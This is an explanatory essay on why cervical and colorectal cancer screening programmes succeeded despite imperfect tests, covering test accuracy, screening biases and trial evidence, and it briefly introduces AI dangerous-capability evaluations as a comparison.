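# Why cervical, colorectal and lung cancer screening worked with imperfect tests, and whether AI testing shares the conditions

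## What screening does and what it means for a test to pay off

Cancer screening means testing people who have no symptoms, to find a cancer or its precursor early enough to act. Early diagnosis, by contrast, begins when someone goes to a doctor with a symptom such as a lump or a persistent cough. Nearly everyone screened is healthy. *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), written for policy-makers by the World Health Organization's European office, estimates that a screening programme tests thousands of people for every one that an early-diagnosis service examines.

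Cervical screening began with the Pap smear, a sample of cells from the neck of the womb that a technician examines under a microscope. Colorectal programmes look for traces of blood in stool or send a camera into the bowel. Lung programmes offer heavy smokers a low-dose CT scan, a detailed X-ray of the chest. The US National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* lists all three among the cancers for which screening saves lives, yet each test misses some disease and raises false alarms. How the programmes made up for these errors matters beyond medicine, because AI companies and some governments now use tests that also make errors to check AI models for dangerous abilities.

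### One person's path through a programme

A woman of 60 lives in a country with a bowel cancer screening programme. A register holds her name and age, and the programme posts her an invitation and a kit for collecting a stool sample. A laboratory checks the sample for blood. If it finds none, she gets a reassuring letter and another invitation in, say, two years. If it finds some, she has a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the whole large bowel with a camera. Colonoscopy is the confirmatory test. It is more accurate than the stool test but more expensive, so the programme gives it only to people whose stool test was positive. The doctor may find and remove an adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, or may find a cancer, in which case she has surgery. Years later, the programme checks what happened to her.

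Every step can fail. The register may not have her address, or she may throw the kit away. The stool test may miss a tumour, and she or her doctor, reassured by the result, may then ignore symptoms that appear a few months later. The test may instead detect blood from a harmless source, causing her weeks of worry and an unnecessary colonoscopy, which carries a small risk of perforating her bowel. She may get a positive result and never go for the colonoscopy. Treatment may come too late to help, or may remove something that would never have troubled her. Needless colonoscopies also take up appointments that people with symptoms are waiting for. WHO concludes that a programme is effective only if every part of this pathway works, and advises against starting one in countries that cannot yet give good care to patients with symptoms.

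### Counting the errors

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. The base rate is the share of the tested group that has the condition. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, which is what someone who tests positive most wants to know.

Suppose a programme tests 10,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease (a base rate of 0.5%). The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

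| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 40 | 498 | 538 |
| Test negative | 10 | 9,452 | 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The test finds 40 of the 50 and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 healthy people, about 498 false alarms. The positive predictive value is 40 out of 538, or roughly 7%. In general form:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

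These figures are invented, but the false alarms are realistic. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Screening Overview (PDQ®)* puts the false-positive rate of common tests such as mammography at 5% to 10% per screen, and considerably higher over repeated rounds.

A screening test can be useful even if more than nine in ten of the people it flags don't have the disease, because it separates people by risk. Before the test, each person had a 1 in 200 chance of having the disease. After a positive result the chance is about 1 in 13, and after a negative one about 1 in 950. Only 538 of the 10,000 people screened need the confirmatory test, and they include 40 of the 50 cases. How many false alarms a programme must tolerate depends heavily on the base rate and on the confirmatory test. The 10 missed cases are a harder problem, since people with a negative result aren't sent for confirmation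 and their disease goes undetected until the next round or until symptoms appear.

The definition of an error also depends on what the programme is looking for. If a Pap smear leads doctors to find a high-grade lesion, a patch of seriously abnormal cells that is not yet cancer, the National Cancer Institute does not class the smear as a false alarm, because such lesions are among its targets.

### The time in which a test can help

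The test helps the 40 people it found only if it detected their disease before symptoms would have revealed it, and if earlier treatment works better than later treatment for at least some of them.

High-grade cervical lesions and adenomas are precursors, abnormalities that are not yet cancer but can become it. Removing them prevents cancer, so a programme that does this well should reduce the number of people who get it. Finding cancer early does not reduce the number of cases and can at most make them less deadly. WHO classes cervical and colorectal screening as detection of precursors, and gives breast screening as its example of early detection.

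The detectable window, which epidemiologists call the sojourn time, runs from when a test can first detect an abnormality to when symptoms appear. A test that can detect smaller growths therefore has a longer window. Nobody can observe the window directly, because doctors treat what they find and so never see how long it would have taken to cause symptoms. Researchers instead infer an average from screening records, and their estimates vary with the method. Geurts, Aarts and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening*, compared estimates from one French stool-test programme. One method gave a window of 2 years and a sensitivity of 75%, while others gave about 5 years and 50%. The estimates can differ this much because a more sensitive test with a short window can produce similar screening records to a less sensitive test with a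 long one.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next is due. *Methodological issues for determining intervals of subsequent cancer screening* (Bae, 2014) gives the example of a patient screened every two years who is diagnosed with stomach cancer less than two years after a clear examination. Some interval cancers were already present at the screen but were missed. Others arose afterwards and grew fast enough to cause symptoms before the next appointment. Programmes use the interval cancer rate as a check on quality because a weak test and a long gap between tests both raise it.

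Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have caused harm, either because it grows too slowly or because the patient would die of something else first. Further investigation can clear up a false alarm, but in overdiagnosis the pathologist correctly confirms that the cancer is there. WHO stresses that doctors cannot tell these patients from the ones whose lives are at risk, so the programme has to offer treatment to all of them.

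### Why survival after diagnosis proves nothing

Longer survival after diagnosis doesn't show that screening works. Patients whose cancers were found through screening nearly always do better on the usual measure, five-year survival (the share still alive five years after diagnosis), but they would do so even if screening had helped no one.

One reason is lead-time bias. The National Cancer Institute illustrates it with a man who develops a cough, learns at 67 that he has lung cancer, and dies at 70. If a scan had found the same cancer when he was 60, he might still have died at 70. In a group of men for whom that was true, five-year survival would rise from 0% to 100% because it is measured from diagnosis, even though none of them lived longer.

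Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours stay detectable for longer, so screening finds a disproportionate share of them. Suppose 10 slow-growing and 10 fast-growing tumours arise in a town every year, and the slow ones are detectable for four years and the fast ones for one. On any given day, 40 slow tumours and 10 fast ones are detectable. A perfect test would therefore find four slow tumours for each fast one, even though the two kinds arise equally often. Slow tumours tend to be less deadly, so patients found by screening look healthier regardless of treatment.

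Overdiagnosis inflates survival rates even more. In another of the institute's examples, 1,000 people have cancers that will progress, and 400 of them are alive after five years. Screening then finds 2,000 more people whose cancers would never have harmed them. Five-year survival rises from 40% to 80%, even though the same 600 people have died.

In a survey described by the National Cancer Institute, 76% of 412 family and general physicians wrongly believed that better five-year survival shows that a test saves lives. An analysis of US cancer records, also cited by the institute, found that changes in five-year survival for 20 major cancers between 1950 and 1996 had little to do with changes in death rates.

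### Measuring what a programme achieves

Randomized trials avoid this problem by measuring from the time people are assigned to a group rather than from diagnosis. Researchers randomly assign people to be invited to screening or not, follow both groups for the same number of years, and count the deaths from the cancer in each. This way, diagnosing cancers earlier or finding harmless ones can't make screening look more effective than it is.

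Some people invited to screening do not attend. Researchers count them anyway, comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited, in what is known as an intention-to-screen analysis. Leaving out the non-attenders would bias the comparison, because people who go for screening tend to look after themselves in other ways and die less often even of unrelated causes. But including them dilutes the measured effect, as does any screening in the control group. In *About cancer screenings and saving lives*, Stracci, Martinelli and colleagues (2024) point out that only 58% of those invited took part in an Italian trial of sigmoidoscopy (a camera examination of the lower bowel), while 47% of the control group in an American trial had a bowel endoscopy anyway. They want trials to report estimates for actual attenders as well. That is reasonable, but those estimates measure what a person gains by attending,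 whereas the intention-to-screen estimate measures what a health service achieves by sending invitations.

Trials count deaths from the screened cancer because almost all are too small to show whether screening reduces deaths overall. Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019) estimated in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* that showing this would take 40,000 to 600,000 people in each group, depending on the cancer.

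The same screening result can look large or small depending on whether it is reported as a relative or an absolute reduction in deaths. In a made-up example from WHO, 75 of 10,000 unscreened people die of a cancer, compared with 50 of 10,000 screened people. The relative reduction is 25 out of 75, or 33%, while the absolute reduction is 25 out of 10,000, or 0.25 percentage points. WHO takes the smaller figure as a sign that screening would not make much difference. That is fair for any one person, but in a country that screens a million people, the same reduction would mean 2,500 fewer deaths.

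Dividing 1 by the absolute reduction gives the number of people a programme must screen to prevent one death, here 400. The number needed to invite comes from the same calculation applied to everyone invited. If only half of them attend, and those who don't attend have the same risk as those who do, the number needed to invite is 800.

Screening can prevent deaths and still do harm. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which grades preventive care for American doctors, defines net benefit in its *Update on Methods* as benefits minus harms. For cancer screening, the benefits are the cancers and deaths prevented, and the harms include false alarms, complications and overdiagnosis. WHO also considers whether screening is value for money, while the National Cancer Institute leaves cost out of its screening reviews. A test pays off when the programme around it leaves people better off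 on balance than no programme would.

The harms of screening can't simply be subtracted from the benefits, because they have no common unit. The leaflet that England's breast screening programme has given to women estimates that screening saves about 1 life for every 200 women screened. It gives the main harm as about 3 women in every 200 being diagnosed with a cancer that would never have become life-threatening. There is no formula for deciding whether the benefit outweighs the harm, and the leaflet leaves that judgment to each woman.

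### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. One common form is the uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without a model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes one in which non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with an advanced model as for those with only the internet. Carrying out a protocol takes more than writing one, and when 153 people attempted multi-stage work in a real laboratory, the researchers found no significant effect from access to mid-2025 models. Developers compare results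 like these with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will add protections or hold a model back. These protections, called safeguards, include refusals, monitoring, restricted access and security.

### The usual explanation

The common account gives three reasons why cancer screening worked despite imperfect tests. First, the disease had a treatable precursor, so a positive result led to a fairly simple procedure that prevented the disease. Second, progression was slow, so a lesion that one test missed would still be there at the next. Third, programmes targeted people at high risk, which raised the base rate and therefore the share of positive results that were true.

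Whether these three conditions explain the success of screening can be checked against past programmes. Each condition is plausible, and together they would make a convenient checklist for AI testing. A programme that succeeded without all three would show that they aren't all necessary, and one that failed despite having them would show that they aren't enough. WHO's own examples already don't fit the claim well, since it names cervical and colorectal screening as the programmes that treat precursors, and lung screening as the one that targets people at higher risk.

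## Cervical cancer and the Pap smear

Of the three cancers, cervical cancer fits the usual explanation best. A doctor can remove its precursor in a short outpatient procedure, and the precursor usually takes years to become cancer. Targeting fits less well, since programmes invite almost every woman in a certain age range rather than only those at high risk.

### From infection to cancer

Virtually all cervical cancers begin with a persistent infection by human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus. Only some types of HPV cause cancer, but these high-risk types are common. Cancer Research UK, in *Cervical screening has saved 100000 lives* (2004), estimated that up to half of young women in Britain catch one by the age of 30. Most infections in young women clear up quickly and do no damage. When one persists, the cells lining the cervix can start to grow abnormally. Pathologists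 call this cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) and grade it from 1 to 3 by how much of the lining's thickness the abnormal cells take up. CIN2 and CIN3 are the high-grade lesions that screening is meant to find. They become cancer if the abnormal cells break through into the tissue underneath.

Many precancerous cervical lesions never become cancer. Cancer Council Australia's clinical guideline *HSIL (CIN2/3)* estimates that 30–50% of untreated CIN2 lesions disappear on their own and about 5% become cancer. For CIN3, about 30% disappear and between 14% and 31% become cancer. These estimates are rough because the studies behind them followed women for different lengths of time, and doctors almost always treat CIN3 when they find it, which ends observation of its untreated course.

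The most direct evidence of how often untreated CIN3 becomes cancer comes from a study since condemned as unethical. Between 1965 and 1974, doctors at the National Women's Hospital in Auckland, New Zealand, withheld treatment from a substantial number of women with CIN3. *Natural history of cervical neoplasia and risk of invasive cancer* (McCredie, Paul and colleagues, 2008) followed 1,063 women diagnosed there between 1955 and 1976. Doctors only took a biopsy from 143 of them, and an estimated 31% of this group developed invasive cancer within 30 years (the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 23% to 42%). The figure was 50% among the 92 women in this group who still had signs of disease in the first two years, and 0.7% among 593 women who had adequate treatment.

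A biopsy can accidentally remove a small lesion, so the risk from a lesion left completely alone may be somewhat higher than 31%. Even so, most of these women did not have cancer three decades later, and there are usually several more chances to find a lesion that screening misses. Removing the lesion is effective but does not eliminate the risk. *Low recurrence rate of high-grade cervical intraepithelial neoplasia after successful excision* cites a British study of 2,116 treated women, 0.58% of whom developed invasive cancer within eight years, about five times the rate in the general population.

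### Taking and reading a smear

A nurse or doctor takes a smear by brushing cells from the surface of the cervix, mainly from the zone where two kinds of lining meet, because most lesions start there. A laboratory stains the cells, and a technician checks them for nuclei that are too large, too dark or irregularly shaped. The result is a grade, from borderline to severe.

A Pap smear can fail because the brush misses the lesion, the technician overlooks a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones, or the sample is unreadable. Raffle, Alden and colleagues (2003), in *Outcomes of screening to prevent cancer*, analysed the records of 348,419 women screened in the Bristol area of England between 1976 and 1996. Nearly 8% of them never had an abnormal result but had to come back at least once because a smear was inadequate.

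Doctors can't diagnose CIN from a smear. If a woman's smear is abnormal enough, she has a colposcopy. A doctor dabs her cervix with dilute acetic acid, which turns abnormal areas white, and looks at it through a magnifying instrument. The doctor takes a biopsy from any suspicious area, and a pathologist grades it. Doctors treat a high-grade lesion by freezing it or cutting it out with an electrically heated wire loop.

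Measuring how much disease a smear misses is difficult because women with normal results don't usually have a colposcopy. In a study in Andhra Pradesh, India, described in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, researchers therefore sent a random fifth of all screened women for colposcopy, as well as everyone who tested positive. The smear had a sensitivity of 78.2% and a specificity of 86.0% for CIN3 and cancer. A laboratory test for HPV DNA did better, at 100% and 90.6%, but only about 2,300 women took part, too few to make the 100% a reliable estimate.

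Refusals led to more missed cases than either test's errors did. Of the women invited, 58% declined to take part, and another 28% refused colposcopy or biopsy. The researchers estimated that the programme may have missed up to 87.6% of cases of CIN3 and cancer for such reasons.

### The evidence from countries that simply started

According to the training website Eurocytology, nobody ran a randomized trial of cervical screening before it began. The evidence for screening is observational, and some of it is very strong.

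The Nordic countries organised screening to very different extents, which made an early comparison possible. *Trends in mortality from cervical cancer in the Nordic countries* (Läärä, Day and Hakama, 1987) compared their death rates between 1965 and 1982.

| Country | Organised screening | Fall in cervical cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Nationwide, widest age range | 80% |
| Finland | Nationwide | 50% |
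| Sweden | Nationwide | 34% |
| Denmark | About 40% of the population | 25% |
| Norway | About 5% of the population | 10% |

Better treatment or changing habits could explain a general fall, but they would be unlikely to follow screening coverage this closely. The comparison has only five data points, though, and women in all five countries could have smears outside the organised programmes. It also can't show how much attending protects an individual woman.

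A working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) approached that question differently, by following women after a normal smear. In *Screening for squamous cervical cancer* (1986), it pooled records from programmes in eight countries. Women with two or more negative smears had more protection than women with only one, especially in the first five years, as expected if a second smear catches some of what the first missed. Screening every year protected women little better than screening every three years, which is good evidence of slow progression and let programmes take far fewer smears. But the low risk among women with several normal smears isn't all due to screening, because these are women who attend and who had no detected lesion to begin with.

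### England before and after 1988

England used smear tests for two decades before they visibly reduced deaths from cervical cancer. Screening in Bristol began in 1966. In 1988 the government relaunched the programme nationally, with a system for inviting women and calling them back, and later paid general practitioners for reaching coverage targets.

The effect of screening is hard to see in national death rates because the underlying risk was changing. In *Effect of screening on cervical cancer mortality in England and Wales*, Sasieni and Adams (1999) estimated that women born in 1957 had about 1.5 times the risk of women born in 1922 at the same age, which they linked to changes in sexual behaviour and contraception. In a model that adjusted for age and year of birth, deaths showed no significant trend over time until the mid-1980s and then fell steadily. They estimated that screening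 prevented about 1,300 deaths in 1997, with a reduction of more than 60% among women under 55.

A model like this overestimates the effect of screening if something else began to reduce deaths at about the same time. Sasieni and Adams acknowledged this risk but knew of no better explanation. They also warned that their confidence intervals did not account for the possibility that the model was wrong.

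It is less clear why screening began to work when it did. Bristol's experience doesn't fit well with the obvious explanation, that the relaunch brought in women who had not been attending. Raffle and colleagues report that the city already had high coverage and good quality control in the 1970s and 1980s, yet its death rate fell only when the national rate did. They think the change came when laboratories widened their definition of an abnormal smear and doctors treated many more women as a result. Among women aged about 40, those born in 1946–51 were almost six times as likely to have had an abnormal result as those born ten years earlier, and the real risk can't have grown that much. If Raffle and colleagues are right, screening programmes made up for the Pap smear's weak sensitivity partly by flagging a great many women who were in no danger.

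In *The cervical cancer epidemic that screening has prevented in the UK*, Peto, Gilham and colleagues (2004) reported that cervical cancer deaths among women under 35 had tripled between 1967 and 1987. Projecting the trends from before 1988, they estimated that without screening the disease would have killed one in 65 British women born since 1950, with deaths eventually reaching about 6,000 a year. They expected screening to prevent at least 80% of those deaths, saving about 100,000 of the 8 million women born between 1951 and 1970 at a cost of roughly £36,000 per life.

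None of the women born since 1950 had reached 40 by 1988. The projection therefore extends a rise among young women, who account for few of the deaths, to the ages at which most deaths happen. Peto and colleagues called their estimates substantially uncertain, particularly because of the effects of the pill and changes in sexual behaviour.

### Comparing women's own screening records

The best English evidence on individual women comes from Landy, Pesola and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of cervical screening on cervical cancer mortality*. They matched each of 11,619 women who got cervical cancer between 2007 and 2013 with two women of the same age and from the same area who had not, then looked up everyone's screening history in existing records. Using these records avoided errors in women's memories of their last smear and bias from women declining to take part.

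The table gives their odds ratios for women aged 35 to 64. Because the disease is rare, an odds ratio of 0.05 means about one-twentieth of an unscreened woman's risk.

| Longest gap between smears | Stage 1A (earliest) | Stage 1B | Stage 2 | Stage 3 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5.5 years | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5.5 to 7.5 years | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 7.5 to 13 years | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
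| Over 13 years, or no smear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Regular screening cut the risk of getting cervical cancer by 82% in this age group and the risk of dying from it by an estimated 92%. The reduction in deaths is larger because cancers in screened women tend to be at an earlier stage. The programme therefore works both by removing precursors and by finding some invasive cancers while they are still easy to cure.

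Landy and colleagues estimated that screening prevents 70% of the deaths from cervical cancer that would otherwise occur in England, about 1,800 a year, and could prevent 83% if everyone attended regularly. They based these estimates on the stage of each cancer and the usual survival at that stage, not on a direct count of deaths.

Women who go for smears may be healthier anyway, which would make screening look more effective than it is. In *Cervical Screening at Age 50–64 Years and the Risk of Cervical Cancer*, Castañón, Landy and colleagues (2014) tested what would happen if unscreened women were twice as likely to fall into the highest-risk group. This raised the odds ratios by 18%, far too little to explain effects of this size, though the doubling was their own judgement of what was plausible. Studies that counted deaths have found smaller benefits. In a Canadian study with 1,052 deaths,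 a smear in the three years or so before diagnosis reduced mortality by 40–72%, depending on age. A Finnish study found a 66% reduction for attending once. A single smear should protect less than a lifetime of them, so these results don't contradict the English ones, but 92% is probably near the top of the plausible range.

### One round of screening in Osmanabad

A randomized trial finally came in 2000, in a rural district of India where almost no one had ever had a smear. *HPV Screening for Cervical Cancer in Rural India* (Sankaranarayanan, Nene and colleagues, 2009) reports the results. The researchers assigned 52 groups of villages, with 131,746 women aged 30 to 59, to four arms. They offered women in three arms a single round of screening, with a different test in each arm. The tests were an HPV test, a Pap smear, and visual inspection with acetic acid (VIA), in which a nurse-midwife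 dabs the cervix with the acid and looks for white patches. Women in the fourth arm received usual care. About four in five of the women offered a test came for it. The table gives the results after eight years, and its last column divides deaths by the number of women in each arm.

| Arm | Women | Positive tests | CIN2 and CIN3 found | Deaths from cervical cancer | Deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
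| HPV test | 34,126 | 10.3% | 245 | 34 | 100 |
| Pap smear | 32,058 | 7.0% | 262 | 54 | 168 |
| VIA | 34,074 | 13.9% | 195 | 56 | 164 |
| Usual care | 31,488 | – | – | 64 | 203 |

HPV testing roughly halved deaths. Deaths in the Pap smear arm were about 17% lower than under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smear may still have helped. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of deaths over 15 years, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit at eight years. The trial also gave women only one smear, whereas the English and Nordic programmes repeated it. A test that misses one case in five can work well when repeated every few years, but it works much less well when done only once.

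The HPV result is hard to interpret. Suba, Cibas and Raab (2009), in a letter also titled *HPV Screening for Cervical Cancer in Rural India*, pointed out that the smear had found as many high-grade lesions as the HPV test. They argued that unnoticed differences in follow-up care must therefore explain the difference in deaths. Sankaranarayanan, Jayant and Shastri replied that care had not differed between the arms and that the HPV test was better at detecting lesions likely to progress.

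The trial's data lend some support to each side. Cancer later developed in 8 of 24,380 women with a negative HPV test and in 22 of 23,762 with a negative smear, so a negative HPV result was clearly more reliable. But among all screened women, including those who had tested positive, 22 in the HPV arm and 27 in the smear arm developed cancer after the screening round. The arms differed by only 5 of these cancers but by 20 deaths, so missed lesions can't explain most of the difference in deaths. The rest must come from the cancers found at screening, from women who never attended, or from chance.

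HPV testing did not reduce the number of cancers over the eight years. There were 127 in the HPV arm and 118 in the slightly smaller usual-care arm, but only 39 of the 127 were advanced, compared with 82 of the 118. The benefit in that period therefore came from finding existing cancers early. Any benefit from removing precursors would take longer to appear, because CIN3 progresses slowly.

VIA did no better than the smear in Osmanabad, but in an earlier trial in southern India it had cut deaths by 35%. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that the earlier trial may have treated more women. Cremer, Conlisk and Felix, in another letter to the journal, stressed that staff in the earlier trial could treat women on the spot instead of having them return for a biopsy result. In the Andhra Pradesh study, VIA detected only 32% of CIN3 and cancer. If treatment explains the difference between the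 trials, a poor test followed by immediate treatment saved more lives than a better test that required several visits.

### What screening costs women

Of every 10,000 women screened in Bristol over 20 years, 1,564 had an abnormal smear, 818 had a biopsy and 543 had an abnormality confirmed. Raffle and colleagues estimated that without screening 80 of the 10,000 would have developed cancer by 2011 and 25 would have died, and that screening would prevent 10 of those deaths.

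Preventing one death meant screening 1,000 women for 35 years. Of those women, more than 150 would have an abnormal result, about 80 would have further investigation and more than 50 would have treatment. These ratios are too favourable to screening, because they include abnormal results only up to 1996 but deaths prevented up to 2011. A nurse taking 200 smears a year would prevent one death in 38 years.

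Raffle and colleagues also calculated that at least 80% of high-grade lesions would never have become cancer. This implies a lower rate of progression than the New Zealand figure of 31% for CIN3 because the Bristol figure includes CIN2, which is much less likely to become cancer. Applying the Australian guideline's progression rates to Bristol's mix of CIN2 and CIN3 suggests that between 11% and 21% of the lesions would become cancer, which is consistent with their estimate. Doctors can't tell which lesions would become cancer, so they treat nearly all of them.

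Peto and colleagues wrote partly in answer to reports that screening prevented too few deaths to justify its costs. They estimated that it saved one life for every 80 women, about twelve times the Bristol rate of one in 1,000. Much of the gap arises because the Bristol count ended earlier in women's lives. The Bristol women born in the late 1950s were in their early fifties in 2011, and Landy and colleagues estimated that, without screening, more than 60% of deaths would occur at 55 or later. Raffle and colleagues thought that up to 40% of women born since 1960 might have an abnormal smear at some point in their lives. Combined with Peto's estimate, that would mean about 32 women with an abnormal result for each life saved, instead of more than 150. The lower number depends on an epidemic that no one can now observe, but a lifetime is the right period over which to judge the programme.

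Treatment also has physical effects. Women who have had part of the cervix removed are more likely to give birth prematurely, and the risk rises with the depth of tissue removed. Treatment doesn't explain all of the added risk, because women with untreated CIN also have more premature births than other women. Surgeons can limit the harm by removing less tissue, and by monitoring some young women with CIN2 instead of operating, since their lesions often regress.

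By any of these estimates, doctors treat many women for each death they prevent. This is tolerable mainly because the treatment is minor. Raffle and colleagues warned against assuming that the same holds for other organs, where removing every suspicious abnormality might do more harm than good.

### HPV testing

Health services have been replacing the Pap smear with the HPV test as the first test. In 2017 Australia switched to an HPV test every five years, and England has tested for HPV first since 2019. Both still use the smear, mostly to decide which HPV-positive women need a colposcopy. The HPV test needs a follow-up test because it detects an infection that usually goes away. In Osmanabad, only 11% of women with a positive HPV test had a high-grade lesion or cancer, compared with 19% of those with a positive smear. For the same reason, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues advise against using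 the HPV test as the first test in women under 30.

Women can rely on a negative HPV test for longer than a negative smear. *What cervical screening is appropriate for women who have been vaccinated* used a computer simulation to compare screening every three years (every five for older women) with screening half as often. Each additional round prevented a further 2.0% of the cancers that would occur without screening or vaccination when it used smears, but only 0.9% when it used HPV tests, because the previous HPV test had missed less. In July 2025 England extended the interval from three years to five for women aged 25 to 49 whose last HPV test was negative.

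Vaccination against HPV, which many countries now offer to adolescents, further weakens the case for frequent screening by making cervical cancer less common. In the same simulation, the vaccine that covers the most HPV types prevented 88% of cervical cancers without any screening.

An HPV test also doesn't require a sample from the cervix, so a woman can take her own with a vaginal swab. Australia has offered this choice to everyone eligible since 2022, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for use in clinics in 2024 and at home in 2025. A woman who tests positive may still need to see a doctor or nurse for a smear, since the swab doesn't collect the right cells for one. Self-sampling could help most among women who don't attend screening at all. *Acceptability and validity of HPV self‐sampling for cervical cancer screening* reports that fewer than 3% of Indian women aged 30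 to 49 have ever had cervical screening, and that the reasons include poor access to clinics and reluctance to be examined.

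## Colorectal cancer and stool blood tests

Like the self-taken HPV swab, a stool blood test is attractive because people can do it at home without anyone examining them. But the HPV test detects the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers, while a stool test detects blood. Bowel cancers don't always bleed, and blood in stool usually comes from something else.

### Two ways to find blood

Most bowel cancers start as adenomas, which typically take ten years or more to become malignant, if they ever do. Passing stool can make the fragile surface of a large growth bleed. The bleeding comes and goes, and small adenomas may not bleed at all. Blood also mixes unevenly into stool, so a sample can miss it even while a tumour is bleeding.

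The older method is the guaiac test, named after a plant resin. People smear stool on cards that contain the resin, and a laboratory adds hydrogen peroxide. If there is blood, its haem (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin) speeds up a reaction that turns the resin blue. According to USPSTF's *Colorectal Cancer* (1996), certain foods can cause a false positive and vitamin C can hide a true one. Aspirin, ulcers and haemorrhoids can also cause real bleeding unrelated to cancer. People usually give six samples from three bowel movements to improve the odds of catching an intermittent bleed.

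The fecal immunochemical test (FIT) uses antibodies that bind to human haemoglobin, so eating red meat doesn't cause a positive result. One sample is usually enough. A machine measures the haemoglobin in micrograms per gram of stool (µg/g), and each programme decides how much counts as positive.

FIT has replaced the guaiac test in many programmes, with good reason. *Interval Cancers in a Population-Based Screening Program for Colorectal Cancer in Catalonia* (Garcia, Domènech and colleagues, 2015) describes a city programme that offered FIT in two health districts and the guaiac test in the other ten. FIT found 26.7 high-risk adenomas per 1,000 people, compared with 3.0 for the guaiac test, and more people agreed to take it. *Interval Cancer in Population-Based Colorectal Screening Programmes* (Vanaclocha-Espí, Pinto-Carbó and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.16 interval cancers per 1,000 guaiac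 tests and 0.35 per 1,000 FITs across four Spanish regions. Neither comparison was randomized, but the differences are large.

### Choosing a cut-off

As with the smear, few people with a negative FIT have the confirmatory test, so it is hard to count the cases FIT misses. Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT)*, avoided this problem by studying 7,398 people in Germany who gave a stool sample before a screening colonoscopy that was already planned. They then applied the cut-offs used in 30 countries to the same samples. The table shows five of them. An advanced precancerous lesion here is an adenoma, or a flatter growth called a serrated lesion, that is at least 1 cm across or looks worrying under the microscope.

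| Cut-off (µg/g) | Used in | Positive tests | Cancers found | Advanced precancerous lesions found | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Flanders | 17.6% | 98.1% | 45.5% | 86.3% |
| 20 | Australia, Italy, Denmark | 8.8% | 88.9% | 29.7% | 94.3% |
| 47 | Netherlands | 5.1% | 79.6% | 20.0% | 97.2% |
| 80 | Scotland | 3.7% | 75.9% | 15.7% | 98.3% |
| 120 | England | 2.6% | 55.6% | 12.2% | 98.9% |

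Only 54 people in the study had cancer, so the cancer figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity for cancer at England's cut-off runs from 41% to 69%. *Clinical Effectiveness of Faecal Immunochemical Test*, an overview of earlier reviews, also shows variation, citing pooled estimates of 74% from one review and 86% from another.

A low cut-off requires many more colonoscopies. Ola and colleagues calculated the results of testing 100,000 people like those in the study. Flanders' cut-off would find 687 of the 700 cancers and require 17,598 colonoscopies, while England's would find 389 and require 2,636. That is about 50 extra colonoscopies for each extra cancer found. The ratio falls to about four for each extra cancer or advanced precancerous lesion, because the lower cut-off would also find about 3,500 more of these lesions. Even if the benefit justifies the extra colonoscopies,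 a country without enough doctors to do them can't use the lower cut-off.

A single FIT misses more than half of advanced precancerous lesions at every cut-off, and at least 70% at most cut-offs. *Fecal Immunochemical Tests Detect Screening Participants with Multiple Advanced Adenomas* reports that a range of stool tests were also less sensitive for stage I cancers, the easiest to cure, than for later-stage cancers. These figures would be discouraging if stool testing depended on removing precursors, as the usual explanation implies. The guaiac test performs even worse, yet it was the first stool test that randomized trials showed to reduce deaths.

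### The Minnesota trial

The first of these trials began in Minnesota in the 1970s. Researchers recruited 46,551 volunteers, mostly aged 50 to 80, and randomly assigned them to a guaiac test every year, a test every two years, or usual care. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Learn About the Minnesota Colon Cancer Control Study*, participants avoided red meat, fish, aspirin, vitamin C tablets and some fruits and vegetables for 24 hours before collecting their samples. Anyone who tested positive went to hospital for examinations that included a colonoscopy.

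*Reducing mortality from colorectal cancer by screening for fecal occult blood* (Mandel, Bond and colleagues, 1993) reported 5.88 deaths from colorectal cancer per 1,000 people over 13 years with annual testing, 33% fewer than the 8.83 with usual care. With testing every two years, there were 8.33 deaths per 1,000, and the difference from usual care could easily be due to chance.

Shaukat, Mongin and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term mortality after screening for colorectal cancer*, followed the same people for 30 years. The relative risk of dying from colorectal cancer was 0.68 with annual testing (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.82) and 0.78 with testing every two years (0.65 to 0.93). The benefit lasted well beyond the last screening round in 1992. Colorectal cancer killed 200 people in the annual group and 295 in the control group, so about one death was prevented for every 160 people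 assigned to annual testing. Deaths from all causes did not differ, which is unsurprising because colorectal cancer accounted for fewer than 3% of deaths even in the control group.

The trial's laboratory rehydrated about 83% of the slides, adding water to the dried stool before testing it. USPSTF reports that this raised the guaiac test's sensitivity from 81% to 92% but lowered its specificity from 98% to 90%. In 10,000 tests, that would mean about 800 more false alarms and roughly two more cancers found. The false alarms added up over years of repeated testing, and within 13 years about a third of everyone screened had had a colonoscopy because of a positive test.

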